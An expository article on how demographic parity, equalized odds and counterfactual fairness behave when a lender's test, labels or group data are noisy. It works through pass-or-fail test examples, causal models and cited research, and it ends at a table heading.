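# Demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness when the decision-maker's data are noisy or proxies

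## The decision problem and the ways its data can be wrong

Algorithmic fairness is a field of statistics and computer science that studies whether institutions' rules for making decisions about people treat social groups justly. Banks use such rules to grant loans, universities to admit students, and courts to decide whom to release before trial. Researchers have proposed dozens of formal criteria of fairness, and three of the best known are demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness. These criteria are easiest to explain for a decision-maker with accurate data, which real decision-makers seldom have. A bank has a credit score with errors in it, repayment records only for the people it once lent to, and often only a guess at an applicant's race. These faults can change what the bank must do to satisfy a criterion, and who is worse off as a result.

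### One lender and two groups

Suppose a lender accepts or rejects applicants from two groups, a and b. For each applicant, A is the group, D is the decision, and Y is the target, meaning what the lender wants to know. Y = 1 if the applicant would repay (a "qualified" applicant) and Y = 0 if not. D = 1 if the lender accepts the applicant. The lender cannot see Y. It has an input X, here the result of a pass-or-fail test of creditworthiness, and a file on past applicants with a recorded label L for whether each of them repaid. L should equal Y but sometimes does not.

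Suppose the test never errs for group a but gets one person in five wrong in group b, say because people in group b have shorter credit histories. The counts below are for 100 applicants from each group, half of them qualified. The example comes from van Rooyen's *Beyond Blackwell* (2026), a paper on how useful noisy evidence can be to a decision-maker, and the numbers are added here.

| Test result | Group a, qualified | Group a, unqualified | Group b, qualified | Group b, unqualified |
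|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (X = 1) | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Fail (X = 0) | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The base rate, the share of a group that is qualified, is 50% in both groups. If the lender accepts everyone who passes, the selection rate, the share of a group that the lender accepts, is also 50% in both. The true positive rate, the share of qualified members who get the loan, is 100% in group a (50 out of 50) but only 80% in group b (40 out of 50). The false positive rate, the share of unqualified members who get the loan, is zero in group a and 20% in group b (10 out of 50).

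"Positive" here means favourable to the applicant. In writing on criminal justice, a false positive is usually a person wrongly flagged as dangerous, so the error harms that person. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in their textbook chapter *Classification* that this reversal often causes confusion.

Accepting whoever passes is a threshold rule, meaning that the decision-maker accepts everyone whose input reaches a set bar. A pass-or-fail test allows only three bars (accept all, accept those who pass, accept nobody), while a credit score allows hundreds. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, work out the best bar for a firm that gains u₊ on every qualified person it accepts and loses u₋ on every unqualified one. The firm does best by accepting people whose chance of being qualified, given X, is above u₋/(u₊ + u₋). If the lender earns 1 on a good loan and loses 5 on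 a bad one, that cut-off is 5/6, or about 83%. Of the 100 people who pass, 90 would repay, so the lender accepts them all and makes 90 − 50 = 40. But a lender that also looks at A will see that only 80% of those who pass in group b would repay. It will then reject everyone in group b, including the 40 qualified people who passed, and make 50.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates in every group. Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates in every group. Counterfactual fairness requires that each person would have had the same decision, or the same chance of it, had they belonged to another group. On these counts, accepting everyone who passes meets demographic parity but violates equalized odds. The counts alone are not enough to determine whether it meets counterfactual fairness.

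### What one wants to judge and what one can see

The example assumes that everyone knows what the test measures, which is often the hard part. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) separate the qualities on which a decision-maker would like to decide (the construct space) from the features the decision-maker can observe (the observed space), and they place the decisions in a third space. In their illustration, a college wants to admit applicants with potential and considers grit, roughly passion and perseverance towards a goal, to be part of it. The college cannot observe grit directly, so it uses a score from a questionnaire in its decision, with whatever errors that score contains.

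An observed feature may be a noisy version of one quality, an unknown mixture of several, or unrelated to any of them, and some qualities that matter may never be measured. Friedler and colleagues argue that because the true qualities are hidden, any claim that a rule is fair rests on a belief about how those qualities relate to the observed features.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, make much the same distinction, drawing on the social sciences, where researchers have long worried about how to measure things like intelligence or social class. They think many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from forgetting this distinction.

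### Five faults in the data

The simplest fault is noise in X. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach, who take the case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, find it very unlikely that his teaching changed that much. In the textbook model of such noise, each reading is the true value plus a random error that averages zero, so the average of many readings approaches the true value.

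Repeating a measurement does not help when X is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that matters. An employer may use years of experience to judge how well an applicant understands a job, a pairing that Friedler and colleagues list. The employer can count the years correctly and still misjudge the applicant's understanding. Income is flawed in the same way as a measure of social position, because even an exact figure misplaces an artist with a large fortune and small earnings.

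Errors in L are harder to notice because people check everything else against the label. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But some offenders escape arrest, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Whether the resulting error runs against Black defendants can depend on the offence. There is good evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. For violent crime, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied incidents with one offender and one victim that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within a given state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. Much of that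 gap arose because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that rearrest data magnify racial disparities instead of reflecting actual risk. They also point out that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested, which makes the magnification difficult to quantify. Together with the findings on robbery and assault, this lack of data suggests assessing the direction of the error separately for each offence.

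A medical case gives clearer evidence because researchers could compare the label with something closer to the truth. US health systems chose patients with complex needs for extra care using a commercial program that predicted future costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients selected for extra help, and removing the disparity would have raised that share to 46.5%. The program's maker confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. A new target that combined predicted costs with predicted illness cut the bias by 86% on one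 measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

A may also be wrong, since many firms have no record of their customers' race and have to estimate it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses such estimates by counting a person with a 70% chance of belonging to group b as 0.7 of a member of b. (The paper's "false positive rate" divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the size of the whole group, rather than by the number of unqualified members, so it changes with the base rate as well as with the errors.) A decision rule can also infer A unintentionally. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that first names on a résumé and browsing histories reveal gender, so deleting A from the data does not stop a rule from depending on it.

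Finally, a file may misrepresent the population because of who is in it, even if every entry is correct. A lender learns whether someone repays only after making the loan, a problem that Liao and Naghizadeh call censored feedback. If the lender in the example keeps records only on the applicants who passed, its file will show a base rate of 100% in group a and 80% in group b, although the true rate is 50% in both. In this example the input determines who enters the file, but in other cases an outcome does. Police data contain only the crimes that somebody brought to police attention, so Fogliato and colleagues treat their own arrest rates as probable upper bounds on the rates for all crimes.

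Ceccon and colleagues compared the harm done by several data faults on seven datasets. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and separately changed favourable labels in that group to unfavourable ones. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than the researchers had expected from the literature, while wrong labels combined with features that revealed group membership did far more. However, one of the datasets is COMPAS, whose labels are based on rearrest, so the data they treated as clean already had the kind of label error they were introducing.

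### Even noise and group-dependent noise

Suppose the lender's test had erred for one person in ten in both groups, instead of one in five in group b alone. In each group, 45 of the 50 qualified people would pass, along with 5 of the 50 unqualified. As before, the test would misjudge 20 of the 200 people, and 90 of the 100 who passed would be qualified. A lender that counts mistakes and ignores A has no reason to prefer either test, which is why van Rooyen compares them. The difference matters to applicants, because under the even test both groups have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, while under the uneven one all the mistakes fall within group b.

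Friedler and colleagues make the same distinction. Noise that is uniform across people may make all decisions worse, but ordinary statistical methods can deal with it. If the noise differs by group, it distorts comparisons between groups. As an example, they cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, work differently for African-American candidates.

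Errors can differ between groups in direction as well as size. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but a study that Jacobs and Wallach cite found that men do so more often and by larger amounts. Averaging over many profiles would not remove that error.

Noise can also be harmful when it affects both groups equally, because the same test result can mean different things in each group. Suppose both groups take the test that errs one time in ten, and only 20 of the 100 people in group b are qualified. Then 18 qualified and 8 unqualified people in group b pass, so a person who passes there has a 69% chance of repaying, compared with 90% in group a.

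### Causal graphs

A table of counts cannot show what would have happened to a particular person in the other group. That requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each variable is produced from others. A causal graph represents the model by drawing an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the equation for the second. In the lender's case, arrows run from Y to X, from A to X, and from X to D. We assume that no arrow runs from A to Y, which is consistent with the equal base rates. The model also contains background variables, which are individual factors that group membership does not affect. The two here are whatever makes a person creditworthy and a glitch, carried by one person in five, that reverses the test result only in group b.

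To work out what would have happened, one infers a person's background variables from the evidence, changes A, and recomputes everything downstream while holding the background fixed. A qualified woman in group b who failed must have the glitch. In group a the glitch has no effect, so she would have passed and got the loan. The answer is less definite for a man in group a, because his result doesn't reveal whether he has the glitch. Under the model, there is only a one-in-five chance that the lender would have decided differently about him in group b.

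A correspondence audit is a simpler experiment that looks similar. Researchers send employers pairs of résumés that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group, such as the name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats these pairs as a direct implementation of counterfactual fairness, which seems to overlook how group membership can affect the rest of the résumé. The audit keeps schooling and work history the same. But if group membership affects which school a person attends, the causal model has an arrow from group to school, and changing A means recomputing the school as well. Whether to draw that arrow is a judgement about the world, and people differ on it. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, therefore ties counterfactual fairness to the causal model of whoever makes the prediction, so two decision-makers with different models may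 satisfy or violate the same criterion to different degrees.

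## The three criteria defined and compared on perfect data

Suppose the data have none of these faults: the lender knows every applicant's group, the recorded label L always equals the target Y, and the lender can tell in advance who will repay. The criteria still conflict. Anyone who first sees this conflict in noisy data will be tempted to blame the data.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of the group:

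P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

An early version of demographic parity was a remedy for bad labels. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, considered training data that came from a biased decision process, or from several sources with different labelling standards. A model trained on such data reproduces the bias, so they looked for an accurate model whose predictions were independent of a chosen yes-or-no attribute. Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, adapted naive Bayes classifiers for the same purpose, partly because companies that ignored the problem risked large fines.

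Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call the criterion statistical parity and define it as the people who get the favourable decision having the same group make-up as the whole population. This is equivalent to accepting both groups at the same rate. If N people apply from group a and N′ from group b, and the lender accepts them at rates q and q′, then group b's share of the loans is q′N′/(qN + q′N′), which equals its share of the applicants, N′/(N + N′), exactly when q = q′. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove the equivalence and note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights uses the version with shares to assess whether profiling discriminates indirectly. The US four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the other group's as a warning sign, is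 based on the same intuition, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Parity constrains the share of each group that the lender accepts, but not which people. If each group has 100 people and half are qualified, the lender could satisfy parity by accepting the 50 qualified people in group a and 50 unqualified people in group b. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, think something like this can happen without malice when the lender has little data on group b. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes a milder case, where a rule is accurate for the larger group and random for the smaller one. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that meets parity between men and women by admitting only the women who had faced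 the fewest barriers.

### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a replacement. It requires the decision and the group to be independent among people with the same target:

P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

The equation equates true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. A lender that accepts the qualified half of group a and the unqualified half of group b fails equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 100% in group a and zero in group b. Equal opportunity requires the equation to hold only for y = 1, so people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and the lender may treat those who would default in any way.

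We can plot each group as a point on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Equalized odds holds when the two points coincide, and equal opportunity holds when they are at the same height. A perfect rule puts both groups in the top left corner. A lottery, which gives everyone the same chance, puts both on the diagonal. The lender's uneven test from the earlier example puts group a in the top left corner and group b at (20%, 80%).

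Hardt and colleagues argue that their criterion gives institutions the right incentive. A perfectly accurate rule always satisfies it, and the more accurate a rule becomes, the easier the criterion is to meet. A lender that predicts badly for group b therefore has a reason to collect better data on that group. The argument assumes that Y is a fair thing to judge people by.

### Counterfactual fairness

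Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what would have happened to one person in another group. Write U for the person's background variables, and D(A←b, U) for the decision that the causal model gives someone with background U once we set the group to b. For a person we observe in group a with input x, the rule is counterfactually fair if, for every possible decision d,

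P(D(A←a, U) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(A←b, U) = d | X = x, A = a)

The same condition must hold for people observed in group b, and for every x. Everything to the right of the bar describes the real person and is the same on both sides, which differ only in the group inside D.

The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues illustrate with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. One group of people also likes red cars but drives no more aggressively than anyone else. In a numerical example, A is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, U is aggression, X is the strength of a person's taste for red cars, and Y is accidents, with X = 2A + U and Y = U. Suppose a driver in group 1 has X = 5.

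1. Infer the background from what we observe ("abduction"). Since 5 = 2 + U, the driver's aggression is 3.
2. Change the group ("action"). Set A to 0 and leave U at 3.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group ("prediction"). The driver's taste for red cars is now 0 + 3 = 3.

If the insurer charges in proportion to X, this driver pays the premium for X = 5 but would have paid the premium for X = 3 in the other group, so the rule is unfair. If it charges in proportion to X − 2A, the driver pays the same premium in either group, because X − 2A is 3 in both. The fair rule has to use A to cancel the group's effect on X, so deleting A from the data, which many people would try first, produces the unfair rule.

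This result is uncomfortable because two drivers with X = 5, one from each group, now pay different premiums although their files differ only in the group. Kusner and colleagues would answer that the drivers differ in aggression, 3 for one and 5 for the other, and that counterfactual fairness compares each driver with himself in the other group. That answer depends on how accurate the equation for X is.

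In the insurance case we can infer U exactly from the evidence, but we can't do so from a pass on the lender's uneven test. Of the 50 people in group b who passed, 10 passed only because the glitch reversed their result. So a woman in group b who passed would have had an 80% chance of passing if she had been in group a. A lender that accepts everyone who passes was certain to give her the loan in group b, so under that causal model its rule is not counterfactually fair.

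A weaker form of the criterion equates only expected decisions:

E[D(A←a, U) | X = x, A = a] = E[D(A←b, U) | X = x, A = a]

Kusner and colleagues write the comparison this way in their supplement. For a yes-or-no decision the two forms are the same, because the expected value of D is the probability that D = 1. They can differ when the decision is an amount. Suppose the lender offers someone $5,000 for certain, but would have tossed a coin between $10,000 and nothing had that person been in the other group. The expected loan is $5,000 either way, but the distributions differ. A stricter form requires the decision itself, not only its probability, to be the same in both worlds. A lottery in which the lender would draw afresh in the other world meets the main definition but not the stricter one. Kusner and colleagues prefer the main definition, partly because it is unclear that adding independent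 chance would be unfair to anyone.

They also reject the simpler test of comparing the average decision if everyone belonged to group a with the average if everyone belonged to group b, because those averages could match even if half the population benefited from their group membership and the other half were harmed by it.

### Why parity and equalized odds conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, T its true positive rate and F its false positive rate. Qualified people make up a share p of the group and the lender accepts a fraction T of them. The others make up 1 − p and it accepts a fraction F of those. The selection rate is therefore

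q = pT + (1 − p)F

Now suppose equalized odds holds, so that T and F are the same in both groups. Using primes for group b and subtracting,

q − q′ = (p − p′)(T − F)

Demographic parity makes the left side zero, so either the base rates are equal or T = F. If T = F, qualified people have no better chance than unqualified ones, and the decision carries no information about the target. Bargh and colleagues state this as a theorem, though others had reached it earlier by a different argument.

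If the base rate is 60% in group a and 40% in group b, a rule that accepts 90% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in each group selects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of group a and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% of group b. The 14-point gap equals 0.2 × 0.7, as the formula predicts. The ratio of the two selection rates is 77%, which would violate the four-fifths rule.

On the graph of error rates, the possible pairs of F and T for a group with a fixed selection rate q lie on a downward-sloping line. The slope is −2/3 for a base rate of 60% and −3/2 for a base rate of 40%. Under demographic parity both groups have the same q, and their lines cross only on the diagonal, where T = F = q, so this is the only point that also satisfies equalized odds. A lottery is one rule that reaches this point, and it is also counterfactually fair because it ignores the group. The three criteria can therefore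 always be satisfied together, but this solution is no use to a lender.

Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, complain that people often take impossibility theorems to mean that two goals are hard to combine, when they mean that the goals cannot be combined at all outside the stated exceptions. That is right about exact equality, but the formula also gives the size of the conflict, which can be small. With base rates of 52% and 48%, the same rule produces a gap of less than three points, which many institutions could accept.

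Greater accuracy makes the conflict worse, because T − F grows as the decision rule improves. By contrast, perfect prediction removes the conflict in the better-known theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, which Patty and Penn discuss in connection with COMPAS. That conflict is between equal error rates and a different criterion, predictive parity, which requires that the people a lender accepts be equally likely to repay in each group, and likewise the people it rejects.

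Demographic parity conflicts much less with equal opportunity than with equalized odds. In an example from Bargh and colleagues, a bank screens mortgage applications from experienced and young workers, of whom 33% and 10% would repay on time. A rule with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The bank can instead keep the true positive rate at 70% and select 30% of each group, but the false positive rate is then 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

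### The perfect predictor

If the lender accepts exactly the people who will repay (D = Y), its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Its selection rates equal the base rates, 60% and 40%, so it fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity because they think a rule that matches what people actually do can hardly be discriminatory.

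A lender with perfect foresight can still meet parity by making some mistakes on purpose. The table shows the least harmful ways to do so at three selection rates, for 100 applicants from each group. As before, a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 5. Without the parity requirement, the lender would make a profit of 100.

| Selection rate in both groups | Mistakes in group a | Mistakes in group b | Profit |
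|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Rejects 20 qualified people | None | 80 |
| 50% | Rejects 10 qualified people | Accepts 10 unqualified people | 40 |
| 60% | None | Accepts 20 unqualified people | 0 |

Each row contains 20 mistakes. No rule can meet parity with fewer, because moving a group's selection rate one point away from its base rate causes at least one mistake per 100 people. A profit-seeking lender will choose the first row. It then satisfies demographic parity by turning away 20 good customers from group a, without making anyone in group b better off.

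Whether the perfect predictor is counterfactually fair depends on why the base rates differ. Kusner and colleagues consider a world in which prejudiced employers keep some people out of work, and people without work default. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people in each group have the skills for a steady job, that a third of the skilled people apply to an employer who refuses anyone from group b, and that people repay if and only if they have a job. Then 60 people in group a repay, and 40 in group b. The perfect predictor is not counterfactually fair, because it rejects 20 people in group b who would have had a job, and so a loan, had they belonged to group a.

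Lending to everyone with the skills is counterfactually fair, since in this model the group has no effect on skills. The selection rate is 60% in both groups and everyone who would repay gets a loan, so the rule also meets demographic parity and equal opportunity. It fails equalized odds, because 20 of the 60 people in group b who will default get loans and none of those in group a do. The profit is zero, as in the last row of the table, but here all 20 bad loans go to people employers turned away.

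The base rates could instead differ because the bank advertised mainly to the better-off members of group a. A person's group would then have no effect on whether they repay, and the perfect predictor would be counterfactually fair but still fail demographic parity.

Hardt and colleagues accept a rule that Kusner and colleagues may reject. More data would not settle the disagreement, which is over whether a lender may take Y as given when someone else's injustice helped produce it. Kusner and colleagues concede that their answer may look unfair to banks, which would have to lend at rates that do not match the chances of success. They hope such lending will raise those chances over time.

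*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) offers a compromise for medicine, where a treatment can help or harm depending on whether the patient is really ill. The compromise requires equal predictions across the two worlds only if the person's outcome would be the same in both. The outcome would differ for the 20 people whom employers turned away, so the perfect predictor passes. That seems sensible for a doctor, who has to treat the illness the patient actually has. It is less obviously right for a lender, whose predictions would still reflect the employers' prejudice.

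### What each criterion requires us to know

Checking demographic parity requires only each applicant's group and decision, which is its great practical advantage. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the label untrustworthy, but warns that it misleads when base rates differ. Checking equalized odds also requires the true target for every applicant, including those who were rejected.

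Both checks depend only on how often each combination of decision, target and group occurs. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". With two groups and yes-or-no decisions and targets, there are eight counts, and a regulator could work from them without seeing the lender's formula. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations that seem quite different in fairness can produce identical counts, so no oblivious criterion can distinguish them.

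Checking counterfactual fairness requires the decision rule, its inputs and a causal model. The definition does not use the true target, although a lender will normally want it for fitting the model and making useful predictions.

Counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model, and no experiment could confirm all of it. Suppose half of each group passes a test. In one model, the same people would pass whichever group they belonged to. In another, everyone's result would be reversed if they belonged to the other group. Both models predict a 50% pass rate in each group, even if people could be assigned to groups at random. But accepting everyone who passes is counterfactually fair only under the first model, because under the second every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva,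 2024) makes the same point with bell-shaped scores, in reply to the claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) that the two criteria are nearly equivalent.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the disputed causal link from group membership to schooling determines whether adjusting for education removes discrimination or hides it.

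These requirements suggest which data faults will interfere with a check of each criterion:

| Fault | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy or proxy input X | No effect on the check | No effect on the check | The model must describe the noise correctly |
| Wrong label L | No effect | Distorts both error rates | Matters if the lender fits the model to L |
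| Guessed group A | Distorts the selection rates | Distorts both error rates | Distorts the inferred background |
| People missing from the file | No effect if every applicant's decision is on file | Distorts the rates if the lender never learns who among the rejected would have repaid | Can distort the fitted model |
| Wrong causal model | No effect | No effect | Can reverse the verdict |

Noise in X (the first row) changes the selection rates and error rates themselves, and therefore which rules a lender can use to satisfy the criterion. Anyone who knows A and Y can still measure those rates correctly.

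## A pass-or-fail test that is noisier for one group

The only fault in the lender's data is noise in the test, which errs more often for one group. The repayment records are correct, the lender knows the test's error rate in each group, and half of each group is qualified. Suppose for now that the lender considers rejecting someone who would repay as bad as accepting someone who would not.

Without any fairness criterion, the lender does best by accepting everyone who passes. It then makes 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, all in group b, for an error rate of 10%. Knowing each applicant's group would not help, because in both groups most people who pass are qualified and most who fail are unqualified.

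The lender may also leave some decisions to chance. If it ignores the group, it accepts someone who passed with probability s₁ and someone who failed with probability s₀. For example, s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0 if it accepts everyone who passed and no one who failed, and s₁ = s₀ if it holds a lottery.

### Demographic parity

Half of each group passes, so the selection rate is ½s₁ + ½s₀ in both. Every rule that ignores the group therefore meets demographic parity. This includes the rule the lender already prefers, so the lender loses nothing by meeting the criterion.

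Demographic parity also does not detect the unequal errors, because the 10 qualified people in group b who fail and the 10 unqualified people who pass cancel out in the selection rate. The two kinds of error would still cancel out if a coin toss decided group b's results.

The errors cancel exactly only because half of each group is qualified. If a share p of a group is qualified and the test errs for a share n of the group, the pass rate is p + n(1 − 2p). If 20% of each group were qualified, 20% of group a would pass and 32% of group b. Accepting everyone who passes would then violate demographic parity in favour of group b, which has the worse test.

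### Equalized odds when the group is hidden

Suppose the lender cannot see which group an applicant belongs to. Qualified people in group a always pass, so their true positive rate is s₁. In group b, 80% of qualified people pass and 20% fail, so theirs is 0.8s₁ + 0.2s₀. Setting the two equal gives

0.2(s₁ − s₀) = 0

and so s₁ = s₀. The false positive rates, s₀ in group a and 0.2s₁ + 0.8s₀ in group b, lead to the same condition. Only a lottery complies, and equal opportunity is no easier to meet than equalized odds, because the true positive rates alone force this result.

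A lottery that accepts each applicant with probability s rejects a share 1 − s of the qualified half and accepts a share s of the unqualified half. Its error rate is ½(1 − s) + ½s = 50% for any s, so the lender gains no accuracy from having run the test.

With the even test, which is wrong for one person in ten in each group, accepting everyone who passes already satisfies equalized odds. Requiring equalized odds therefore leaves the error at 10% with the even test, but raises it from 10% to 50% with the uneven one. Van Rooyen uses the example to show this contrast.

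The derivation doesn't depend on the size of the noise. If the test erred for only one person in a thousand in group b, the 0.2 would become 0.001 and the lender would still have to hold a lottery, which would raise its error from 0.05% to 50%. No sensible regulator would insist on that, and the jump disappears if the criterion may hold approximately. With the original 0.2, if the two groups' rates may differ by up to 5 percentage points, the lender can accept people who pass 25 points more often than people who fail, which reduces its error to 40%. Each extra point of tolerance cuts the error by two points, and at 20 points the lender can again accept everyone who passes.

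### Equalized odds when the group is visible

A lender that sees each applicant's group can use a different rule for each group. In group a, it accepts applicants who passed with probability a₁ and those who failed with probability a₀. The corresponding probabilities in group b are b₁ and b₀.

Hardt and colleagues solve this kind of problem on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Using only the test result, the lender can bring group b to any point in the parallelogram with corners at (0%, 0%) for accepting nobody, (20%, 80%) for accepting those who pass, (100%, 100%) for accepting everybody and (80%, 20%) for accepting those who fail. Group a's test never errs, so its parallelogram is the whole square. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point has to lie within group b's parallelogram.

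Half of each group is qualified, so a true positive rate of T and a false positive rate of F give an error rate of ½(1 − (T − F)). In group b, T − F equals 0.6(b₁ − b₀), which is at most 0.6, so the error rate is at least 20%. The lender achieves 20% only by accepting everyone in group b who passes and nobody who fails. It must then give group a the same true and false positive rates by setting a₁ = 80% and a₀ = 20%, which is equivalent to reversing one in five of group a's correct results at random.

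The error is now 20% in both groups, but group b has gained nothing, since the same 40 qualified people get loans and the same 10 do not. In group a, 10 qualified people lose their loans and 10 unqualified people get one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making the better-off group worse off merely to reduce a disparity. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, find the same effect in college admissions when grades are noisier for one group. The college can satisfy equalized odds by adding noise to the other group's grades, which harms that group without affecting the first group.

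Equal opportunity adds half as much error once the lender can see the group. In group a, the lender accepts 80% of those who pass and nobody who fails, and it keeps the same rule for group b. This makes 10 mistakes in group a and 20 in group b, an error of 15%. The lender could instead leave group a's rule unchanged and raise group b's true positive rate to 100%, but only by accepting everyone in group b, including all 50 unqualified people. The error would then be 25%.

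*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version of both results, using an approximate measure of error. The equal-opportunity rule that does best for the worse-served group leaves the noisier group's rule unchanged and makes the other group's less accurate. If the lender refuses to make the other group's rule less accurate, it has to use a less accurate rule for the noisier group. The theorem assumes that every test result is possible for both qualified and unqualified people, so it doesn't cover a test that never errs, but the pattern here is the same.

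A better test for group b would avoid this choice. Dutta and colleagues show that extra data about an applicant help exactly when they contain information about the target that the existing result lacks. Repeating the same test would not help in the lender's causal model, because the glitch is a fixed attribute of the person and would reverse the result each time. The lender could instead add two tests, each wrong for one person in five but for unrelated reasons, and go by the majority of the three results. The error rate in group b would then fall to 10.4%, and the lender would need to reverse only that share of group a's results.

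This gives some support to Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalized odds rewards better data. Halving the noise in group b from 20% to 10% reduces the lender's error by 5 percentage points without a constraint, and by 10 under equalized odds when the group is visible. The argument fails when the group is hidden and equalized odds must hold exactly, because the lender's error then stays at 50% until all the noise is gone.

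### Counterfactual fairness

We return to the causal model with the glitch, which one person in five carries and which matters only in group b. Counterfactual fairness requires each person's chance of acceptance to equal the chance we would expect, given their test result, if they were in the other group.

Someone in group a who passed is certainly qualified. In group b she would have passed unless she carries the glitch, so she would have had an 80% chance of passing. We already found the same 80% chance for someone in group b who passed, had she been in group a. The same reasoning for people who failed completes the set:

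a₁ = 0.8b₁ + 0.2b₀ (group a, passed)

a₀ = 0.2b₁ + 0.8b₀ (group a, failed)

b₁ = 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ (group b, passed)

b₀ = 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ (group b, failed)

Subtracting the second equation from the first, and the fourth from the third, gives

a₁ − a₀ = 0.6(b₁ − b₀) and b₁ − b₀ = 0.6(a₁ − a₀)

In each group, the gap in approval chances between applicants who pass and those who fail must be 0.6 times the gap in the other group. Each gap must therefore be 0.36 times itself, so both are zero. All four approval chances are then equal, and the lender can comply only by running a lottery, even though it can see each applicant's group.

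The rule that reverses one in five of group a's results satisfies the first two equations but not the last two. Each person in group a has the same chance of a loan as they would have had in group b. But someone in group b who passed is certain of a loan, and in group a her chance would have been only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, because the rule reverses group a's results at random and not according to who carries the glitch. If the lender could see who carries it, it could reverse exactly those people's results and be counterfactually fair with an error of 20%. It would do better, though, to use that information to correct group b's results and make no mistakes.

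*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof that does not depend on these numbers. Suppose a₁ is the highest of the four chances. The first equation makes it an average of b₁ and b₀, neither of which is higher, so both must equal a₁. The third equation then makes a₀ equal to a₁ as well. The same reasoning applies if any of the other three chances is the highest. The argument works whenever a person with any given result might have had any of the possible results in the other group. In the paper's example, where race affects applicants' test scores, a college has to admit everyone with the same probability.

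There are two ways to comply. If group membership shifts everyone's score by the same known amount, as with the drivers who liked red cars, the lender can subtract the shift and use what is left. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such cases are rare in practice. The other way, which Kusner and colleagues recommend as the most straightforward, is to base the decision on something that group membership does not affect. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could comply by admitting people by age, but still not by test score. However, age may be a poor predictor of who will graduate.

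Whether accepting everyone who passes is counterfactually fair also depends on the causal assumptions. The rule would be counterfactually fair if each person's test result would have been the same in either group, and the counts cannot rule that out.

### The answers side by side

The table gives the most accurate rule under each criterion when all mistakes count equally. The last column compares that rule with accepting everyone who passes.

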